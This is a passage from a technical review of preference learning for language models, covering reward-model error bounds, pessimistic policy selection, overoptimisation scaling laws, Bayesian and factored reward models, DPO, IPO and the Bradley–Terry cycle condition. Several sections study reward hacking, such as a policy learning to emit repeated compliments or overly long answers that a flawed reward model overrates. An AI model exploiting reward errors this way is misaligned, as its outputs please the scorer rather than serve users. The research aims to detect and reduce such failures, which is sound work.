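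Whether this concentration is desirable depends on why annotators disagree, but it happens regardless of the reason. If a question has one right answer and 80% of annotators find it, a policy that reproduced their choices would be wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can remove such random errors. They also imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If these shares were p*, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference would give the most popular answer more than 99.99% of the time.

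*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) distinguishes learning calibrated probabilities from choosing actions. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood does the first, and training the policy with a small β does the second. Gans argues that concentrating a model on one fixed objective helps if that objective is stable and correct, but makes the model less useful when its users' goals vary or change.

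Developers who want to reproduce p* need a different objective. Xiao and colleagues prove that the optimum is exactly proportional to e^r if the KL penalty is replaced with −log π(y|x). This term rewards variety without comparing the policy to π_ref. When they tried this on the small language model OPT-1.3B, its text became unreadable, likely because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and together get a large share of the total probability even if each has a low reward.

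They then applied the new term only to responses to which the reference policy assigned a reasonably high probability. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's choice probabilities and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average length of the policy's responses also rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Because the divergence was measured against the reward model's predictions, the reduction does not show that the policy matched people's preferences better.

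Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two terms. One, weighted by α, favours variety, and the other, weighted by β, favours text that is likely under the reference policy. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p*^(1/α), so developers can set α to 1 to keep the annotators' proportions and choose β separately. In their experiments, they fitted policies directly to preference labels and got the best results with α between β and 1. Quality fell at higher values of α, possibly because the policy was also reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

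## Why a good fit can still give a bad policy

Maximum likelihood averages the reward model's error over the pairs that annotators compared, so an error on a rare kind of response barely affects the fit. Policy training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of response, training can make that kind common.

Suppose one in a million responses from the reference policy is a page of repeated compliments. These responses have a latent reward of −5 and all others have 0, but the reward model gives the compliments +5 and scores the rest correctly. A dataset of 100,000 pairs will probably contain no such responses, so neither the training loss nor a test on new pairs reveals the error. The optimal policy produces the compliments 2% of the time at β = 0.5, 95% of the time at β = 0.3, and almost always at β = 0.1. In practice, training samples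 too few responses to find every error this rare, but there are so many such errors that it can still find some.

The underlying problem is poor coverage. Coverage means how well the compared responses span those that a trained policy might produce.

### What the estimation bound averages

The full form of the error bound by Zhu and colleagues makes the problem precise. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The vector φ lists the features of a response and θ gives their weights. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry with true weights θ*, and maximum likelihood gives the estimate θ̂ from n labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

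‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a constant, and γ is smaller when rewards can be larger, because a nearly certain choice carries little information. The full bound also has a regularisation term for cases where the comparisons leave some features untested.

The subscript Σ means that the norm, which measures the size of the error, depends on the data. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the fitted and true reward differences, taken over all the compared pairs. The bound therefore limits the typical error on pairs that annotators compared. If a certain feature differs by 1 in one pair out of 10,000 and is the same within every other pair, an error of 10 in that feature's weight alone gives a norm of only 0.1.

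### One unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this gives a bad policy no matter how many labels developers collect. The case has one prompt, four responses, and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
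| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n labels. These responses differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of its weight is accurate when n is large. The remaining label compares responses 2 and 3, and it is the only evidence about the first feature's weight. Response 3 has a true reward higher by 1, but the annotator prefers response 2 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

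When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight instead of −1. Zhu and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights, which keeps this estimate finite, at about 1.36 when n is large. But responses 1 and 2 both have the first feature, so the wrong sign ranks them above responses 3 and 4. A greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, then picks one of the two worst responses, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of response 4.

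A 27% chance of losing at least 1 gives an expected loss of about 0.27. The paper states a more cautious lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. One step of its proof applies only when n is above 500, but the same reasoning gives an expected loss of more than 0.25 for smaller samples too.

The fit still satisfies the estimation bound. With 10,000 labels, the error of 2.36 in the first weight contributes only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. The example is artificial in keeping the number of informative comparisons at one, which in an ordinary dataset would grow with n. But responses can differ in so many ways that any real dataset will have few labels on some of these differences.

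### Choosing a policy pessimistically

The same paper proposes a pessimistic estimator, which discounts scores backed by little evidence. Developers first find all the weight vectors within the bound's distance of the maximum-likelihood estimate. For each policy, they compute the lowest average reward under any of these vectors. They then choose the policy whose lowest average reward is highest.

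For linear rewards this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the fitted reward:

pessimistic value = fitted reward − ρ · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖.

Here ρ is the distance allowed by the bound, φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, and v is a reference vector, needed because labels determine only differences in reward. The penalty is large when φ̄ differs from v in features that differ in few of the labeled pairs.

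In the example with n = 10,000, ρ = 0.03 and response 3 as the reference, nearly every pair tests the second feature, so the penalty for relying on it is 0.03. Only one pair in 10,000 tests the first feature, so its penalty is 100 times as large, or 3. The pessimistic values of the four responses are −1.54, −1.64, 0 and 0.07. The estimator correctly picks response 4, even though no annotator saw it, because the labels on responses 1 and 2 cover its only relevant feature.

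Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's loss is at most a constant times the product of the estimation bound and a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy. The data need not cover bad policies, because a lack of evidence counts against them. In the four-response example, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No method can improve on the general guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The guarantee is weak if the data cover the best policy poorly, but it also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the labels cover well.

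Developers can't apply this method directly to a neural network, because they can't compute the set of plausible reward functions exactly. The theory is also weaker for nonlinear rewards, because the paper's error bound then contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of labels grows.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. When annotators compare responses sampled from π_ref, responses that are rare under π_ref are usually rare in the labels too, so penalising the policy for favouring them roughly penalises it for favouring responses with few labels.

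The two penalties can differ greatly. If the policy always gives a response that π_ref gives one time in a million, the KL penalty is 13.8β, only twice the penalty for a one-in-a-thousand response. In the linear model, the penalty for relying on a feature tested by one pair in a million is about 32 times as large as for a feature tested by one pair in a thousand. The KL penalty also does not account for what responses have in common. If π_ref produced the four responses as often as they appear in the labels, it would never produce response 4, so the penalty would rule out the best response and restrict the policy to the two worst ones.

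### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how the true reward changes as a policy trains against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

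They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The score tended to keep rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

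best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a larger b makes both peaks come earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

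Larger reward models had smaller values of b and higher peak gold rewards. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normal, with variances V and W. A response that scores one point higher then has a true reward V/(V + W) higher on average. If W is a quarter of V, this is 0.8, so optimisation still raises the true reward, but by less than the score. For the true reward to fall, errors must behave differently among high-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from typical answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding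 length after it stops helping. They attribute most of the decline to such failures outside the training distribution.

Gao and colleagues' results also help assess the KL penalty as a substitute for pessimism. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold reward whenever they were the same distance from the starting policy, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

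*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

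Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of rewards with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

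s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws is typically no more than about s√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this ceiling, and only more labels can.

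The ceiling rises slowly, and with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Experiments over this range used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so this test doesn't establish the exact form, though √(log M) fit better for the larger reward models.

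This is good evidence that the returns to more labels diminish sharply, at least when the labels come from another model. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, without training a policy. The theory also assumes that a label on one response gives no information about similar responses, but reward models are useful because they generalise.

### Why accuracy does not predict the result

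*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy very slowly. For example, rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but they make the first policy update only a hundredth as large.

Training raises the expected reward slowly when the reward has low variance over responses sampled from the current policy, meaning that the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times longer. Rescaling the scores doesn't always help, because a reward model may separate rare responses widely and common ones hardly at all. The variance also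 depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may train another slowly.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. A sixth reward model compressed the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. They put all the models' scores on a common scale.

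| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts with the policy's own pairs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% of prompts | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% of prompts | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% of prompts | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% of prompts | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

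The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model, and a handful of reward models can't establish a general relationship. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

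These results concern the speed of training, not its final outcome. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate models generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have the speed problem because it only needs the best response to score highest.

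### Labelling the policy's own responses

The most direct way to improve coverage is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses raised the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13 points. Replacing the pairs for only half of the prompts achieved most of that gain and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by only 0.4 points, which suggests keeping some old labels when adding new ones. Reward models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback tended to train the policy poorly and lead to overoptimisation.

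Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of repeated labelling. Suppose developers refit the reward model k times, and the policy moves a distance d/k after each fit. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the true reward. The total is

d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is bd log k more than a single round gives. Four rounds would add 1.39bd, for example. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over repeated rounds. The curve must also fail when the rounds become very short, since it would otherwise promise unlimited reward.

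The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair of responses whose difference in features is covered worst by the existing labels. In the four-response example, developers would next compare responses 2 and 3 instead of collecting more labels on responses 1 and 2. A few dozen of these new labels would make it very unlikely that the fitted first weight is positive.

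*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing pairs, instead concentrates on differences that affect the policy. It modifies the usual practice of sampling both responses from the current policy π. PILAF defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which is high for responses that training has made more likely. It then forms two new policies, one by multiplying π by the exponential of this reward and the other by dividing π by it, and normalises both. The first continues in the direction training has taken, and the second moves back towards π_ref. The theoretical version of PILAF draws one response from each new policy at least half the time, and otherwise draws both from π.

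Suppose β = 1, π_ref is uniform over A, B and C, and π gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy that continues further gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the policy that moves back is π_ref. PILAF would draw one response from each of these two policies about 58% of the time.

The logistic function in the ordinary likelihood compresses large reward differences, so the likelihood's gradient responds to errors differently from the gradient of the policy objective. Feng and colleagues prove that sampling from this mixture, with a matching weight on each prompt, compensates for the difference. To a first approximation, improving the likelihood then moves the policy in the direction that raises its true objective fastest. The proof assumes that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

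They tested a simpler version of PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward model supplying the labels. When they collected new labels after each epoch, it matched the usual sampling with over 40% less annotation and computation. But they fitted the policy directly to the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much PILAF would reduce annotation and computation in two-stage RLHF. It also doesn't show whether people would label these pairs as consistently as the reward model did.

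### Allowing for uncertainty in the score

Other remedies change the reward model so that poorly supported scores have less influence. One is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble. Where the models disagree, the labels probably leave the reward uncertain, and developers can use the average or lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its models share, and training and running several large models takes a lot of compute.

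A Bayesian reward model starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it on the labels. The proof by Aouad and colleagues shows why this could help in principle. They score each response by its average reward given the labels, so a response with no relevant labels gets an average score instead of an accidental high one. Any policy developers then choose has an expected true reward equal to its expected score, so overoptimisation can't occur. Maximum likelihood offers no such guarantee. But the Bayesian guarantee requires the right starting distribution and the right model of the annotator, and no one knows either for language.

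*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical version. Its network represents each response by a set of random, non-negative factors and multiplies these by random weights that all responses share. The prior distributions favour solutions with few active factors, which is meant to make the model rely less on incidental features such as length.

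With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the methods had the following accuracies.

| Method | New pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian model | 74.2% | 72.5% |

With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble scored 67.0% on RewardBench, the single model 68.2%, and the Bayesian model 73.2%. The Bayesian approach gained only half a point there when the team applied it to a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model. It also reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on a set of pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer.

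The evidence that it produces better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version to train two policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, five scores rose and three fell. The average gain was about 7.5 points, largely from one trivia test. The other policy gained about 0.2 points on average. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of responses from the trained Llama policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31% of the time. This comparison shows that training helped, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary reward model would have helped less, because it didn't include a policy trained with one.

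Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, address misleading features more directly. They split the network's summary of a response into two parts and compute the reward from only one. Training pushes information that predicts preferences out of the other part, leaving it to hold features such as length or flattery. They report better policies and less sensitivity to both features. But the labels still determine what counts as predictive, so if the longer response usually wins in the training data, length can end up in the part that produces the reward. Only comparisons in which the longer response isn't usually the better one would correct this.

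## Fitting the policy directly with the same likelihood

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that each reward function has exactly one optimal policy under the KL penalty. The policy can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and developers can train the policy by maximum likelihood as they would a reward model.

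### Deriving the loss

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Developers can't compute the normalising sum Z(x). But annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards, so it cancels:

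P(y_w preferred) = σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The DPO loss on a label is minus the logarithm of this probability. It is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the implicit reward r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) in place of r_φ.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so their implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is 1.31 below the original reward, so the differences between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward function into an implicit reward. If the policy can represent any distribution, the substitution therefore loses nothing about the reward that the labels could have determined.

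The gradient also has a familiar form:

∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

As in reward modelling, a label gets more weight in the gradient when the current model gives the annotator's choice a low probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text. Training requires only the probabilities that π and π_ref give to the responses in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything.

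The DPO loss uses only the two compared responses, which saves compute but doesn't control how much probability other responses receive. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss at β = 1 improves from 0.69 to 0.18. The 14 percentage points that the two responses lose go to responses that no annotator compared.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and was better at controlling the sentiment of text. Like reward modelling, DPO assumes that each response has a scalar latent reward, that all annotators share it and that their choices follow the logistic function. Because β is part of DPO's likelihood, developers who want to change it must fit the labels again, whereas in two-stage RLHF they can reuse the reward model.

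### When the two routes agree

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare two-stage RLHF and DPO by the value of the final policy, meaning its average true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, both methods reach the best possible value if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy. Two-stage RLHF recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and then maximises it. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward has the same differences as the true reward between responses to the same prompt.

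Both methods can also produce the same wrong policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider a reward model that can represent the implicit rewards of the available policies and no others. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so they produce the same policy even with few labels and poor coverage. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policy.

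Real networks have limited capacity, and developers often use different sizes for the reward model and the policy. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues analyze the case where one or both model classes are too small, still assuming unlimited labels.

| Misspecified class | Value of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Neither | Both methods reach the optimum |
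| Policy only | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well |
| Reward only | DPO does at least as well |
| Both, with equivalent classes | The same for both methods |
| Both, with one class larger | Either method can do better |

Several of these cases arise in a small example where a prompt has two good responses, each with a true reward of 1, and one bad response with a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1. Without restrictions, the optimal policy splits almost all of its probability between the two good responses and achieves a value of 0.96.

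Now suppose the policy class forces the log-probability of the bad response to be the average of the other two. The policy can still avoid the bad response by nearly always giving the same good one, for a value of 0.89. Two-stage RLHF finds this solution because it has the true reward and optimises the policy against it. DPO stays at the uniform distribution, with a value of 0.67, and gives the bad response a third of the time. Favouring one good response would contradict the annotators' even split between the two and rank the other good response below the bad one. Both effects lower the likelihood, though they hardly reduce the policy objective. Changing β or the reward gap makes no difference. In a similar example, Shi and colleagues show that collecting new labels with the PILAF sampler doesn't help either.

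Moving the restriction to the reward model reverses the result. If the bad response's reward has to be the average of the other two, the best fit gives all three the same reward, so reinforcement learning gets no signal to move the policy away from uniform. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches 0.96.

When both classes are too small, even a wrong reward function can help. In one of the paper's examples, the only available reward function favours one good response but ranks the other below the bad one. Two-stage RLHF reaches a value of 0.73 with this function, while DPO again stays at 0.67. In another example, a larger reward class makes two-stage RLHF worse than DPO, but by less than 0.00001 in value. This proves that neither method is always better, but it gives developers no reason to worry about that particular failure.

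The choice of compared responses also matters here. Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy and collects new labels on them. Shi and colleagues give the three responses true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 at β = 1, keep the averaging restriction on both classes and limit how far the policy can move. Under these conditions, ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF give the best response about 59% of the time, and online DPO gives it 87% of the time. As the policy improves, it rarely produces the second-best response, so the comparisons that the model class can't fit have less influence on training. Two-stage RLHF could also refit its reward model on new labels, but this comparison doesn't allow it to.

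### Why the policy may need more labels

A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the response is written. Suppose a response can start with either of two openings, and its reward is 1 if it has a good ending and 0 otherwise, whichever opening it has. The reference policy reaches a good ending 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% after the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the first opening by 2.2. The reward model only has to recognise a good ending, but DPO must also learn how often each opening leads to one.

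Shi and colleagues derive a finite-data result from this difference. In their task, each response has two tokens and the reward is a weighted sum of features. The first token's reward weights are sparse, with only k of the d weights nonzero. DPO must learn these weights plus a correction for what is likely to follow the first token, and that correction can involve all d features.

With n labels and d features, DPO's mean squared error on the compared pairs is at least of order d/n once n is roughly d² or more. A reward fit that allows at most k nonzero weights has an error of about (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant and k = 10, the reward fit's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

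The reward model's advantage over DPO depends on using the sparsity when fitting it. Ordinary maximum likelihood without a sparsity constraint has a guarantee of order d/n, even for the reward model. Searching for the best k features is impractical when d is large, and the usual substitute, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, has a weaker guarantee of √(k log d/n). This guarantee is no better than d/n for the large n at which the lower bound on DPO applies, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the penalized fit.

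The proof also treats the second token's weights as known, and it doesn't directly extend to three or more tokens. With a single token and a linear reward, there is no gap. Shi and colleagues do offer some evidence that real preferences are sparse, citing a study in which an effective reward model, fitted on top of frozen features, used only 4.2% to 7.5% of them.

### Testing the cases on a language model

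Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, running each experiment three times. They trained the starting policy on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and used an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. They then trained the policy on 10,000 prompts and evaluated it on another 2,000. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scalar head.

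Two-stage training did better with the weak policy and the true reward, and online DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward model. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. They then multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, with neither the policy nor the reward model restricted. Two-stage training clearly did better at the largest scale, where their theory predicts that the online DPO loss differs most from the policy objective.

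The result of the weak-reward comparison probably reflects online DPO's better data as well as its larger model class. The reward model learned from a fixed set of about 9,000 labels, whereas online DPO used choice probabilities computed from the true reward on the policy's own responses. The two-stage runs also replaced PPO with a regression on reward differences, for stability.

A separate experiment compared an ordinary reward model with a DPO policy trained on the same labels, varying the number of labels from 1,000 to 9,000. In one task the labels recorded which response was better, and in the other, which was safer. As labels became scarcer, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both tasks. This supports the claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies, but not the explanation that this is because rewards are sparse.

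### What a separate reward model can add

Swamy and colleagues begin by asking why two-stage methods usually produce better policies than DPO, even though fitting a reward model can only lose information about annotators' preferences. The reward model gets that information only from the labels, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements.

They reproduced the gap in a controlled experiment with Pythia models summarising Reddit posts. Every policy started from the same supervised model and used the DPO loss. They trained one policy directly on the human labels. For the other, they fitted a reward model to those labels, used it to rank 25 of the policy's summaries for each post, and trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. The second policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both had fewer labels. A round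 of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same labels.

The evidence went against several explanations for the gap. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so better regularisation can't account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the policy's samples barely helped, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The benefit also remained when all the labels came from a narrow set of responses.

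"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" favours an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. On this account, the reward model learns a simple reward that fits the labels, and reinforcement learning searches only for policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The reward model thus adds the assumption that good responses are easy to recognise, and reinforcement learning uses computation to find a policy based on that assumption.

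Swamy and colleagues then tried tasks where the gap should disappear. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, the reward model raised the win rate by only about 1 point. They also tried ROUGE-L as the true reward, which is hard to judge without the reference summary but easy to maximise with it. The reward model gave no improvement there, although another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

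The hypothesis fits Shi and colleagues' sparse example well, where the reward is simple because only a few features matter, but the matching policy is complicated. It also explains how a gap can appear between two networks of the same capacity, which could not happen if both found the best fit over the same functions. But a policy class that is too small would give the reward model a similar advantage. With unlimited labels, the advantage should vanish if it comes from a shortage of data and remain if the policy class is too small. A gap that stays constant across the available dataset sizes doesn't show which explanation is right.

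A reward model can also be too simple to represent what annotators value. Two-stage RLHF then resembles the case in which only the reward class is too small, and DPO should eventually do better.

### IPO and near-unanimous labels

Maximum likelihood gives an infinite reward difference when one response wins every comparison, and DPO passes this problem to the policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best-fitting policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. This can happen even when annotators disagree. If 80% of them prefer a response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous.

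Two-stage RLHF has some protection because developers stop training the reward model early or regularise it. This keeps the reward differences finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Developers can also stop DPO early, but DPO has no separate reward model to limit the differences.

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces log-odds with probabilities. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer overwhelm the penalty. The loss on each label is

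(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the best fits give the preferred one these probabilities:

| β | Share of labels favouring it | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.999999 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 0.993 |

At the same β, IPO therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy. Its objective no longer relies on the Bradley–Terry model, but it depends on which responses the policy is compared against. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the loss for setting the same target, 1/(2β), for every labelled pair, however much better the preferred response is. Where annotators disagree, the target would average out to a smaller value only if the pair were labelled more than once. Azar and colleagues tested IPO against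 DPO only on small illustrative problems, where IPO did stay closer to the reference policy.

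## Whether a scalar reward can represent the choices

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but reward modelling and DPO both assume that one number per response determines the choice probabilities in every comparison. Developers can test this assumption without knowing the rewards, because it restricts which combinations of choice probabilities are possible.

### The cycle condition

Let ℓ_AB be the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B, so that ℓ_BA = −ℓ_AB. Suppose that a chain of comparisons connects all the responses and that no choice is certain. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fits the choices if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For three responses, this means

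ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0.

This is the earlier rule that odds multiply across pairs, written in logarithms. If scalar rewards represent the choices, the sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which equals zero.

Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, some set of rewards reproduces every observed log-odds. One response, O, gets a reward of 0, and the reward of any other response is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to O. Every chain gives the same sum, because following one chain to O and another back forms a cycle, which sums to zero. If annotators compared A with B, one chain from A goes through B, so r_A = ℓ_AB + r_B, and the difference between the two rewards is the observed log-odds. Choosing a different O adds the same constant to every reward.

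The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitive preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The majorities rank the responses consistently, but each preference has log-odds of about 1, so the sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the model requires 0. To fit the model, the log-odds of A over C would have to be 2, which means annotators would prefer A to C about 88% of the time.

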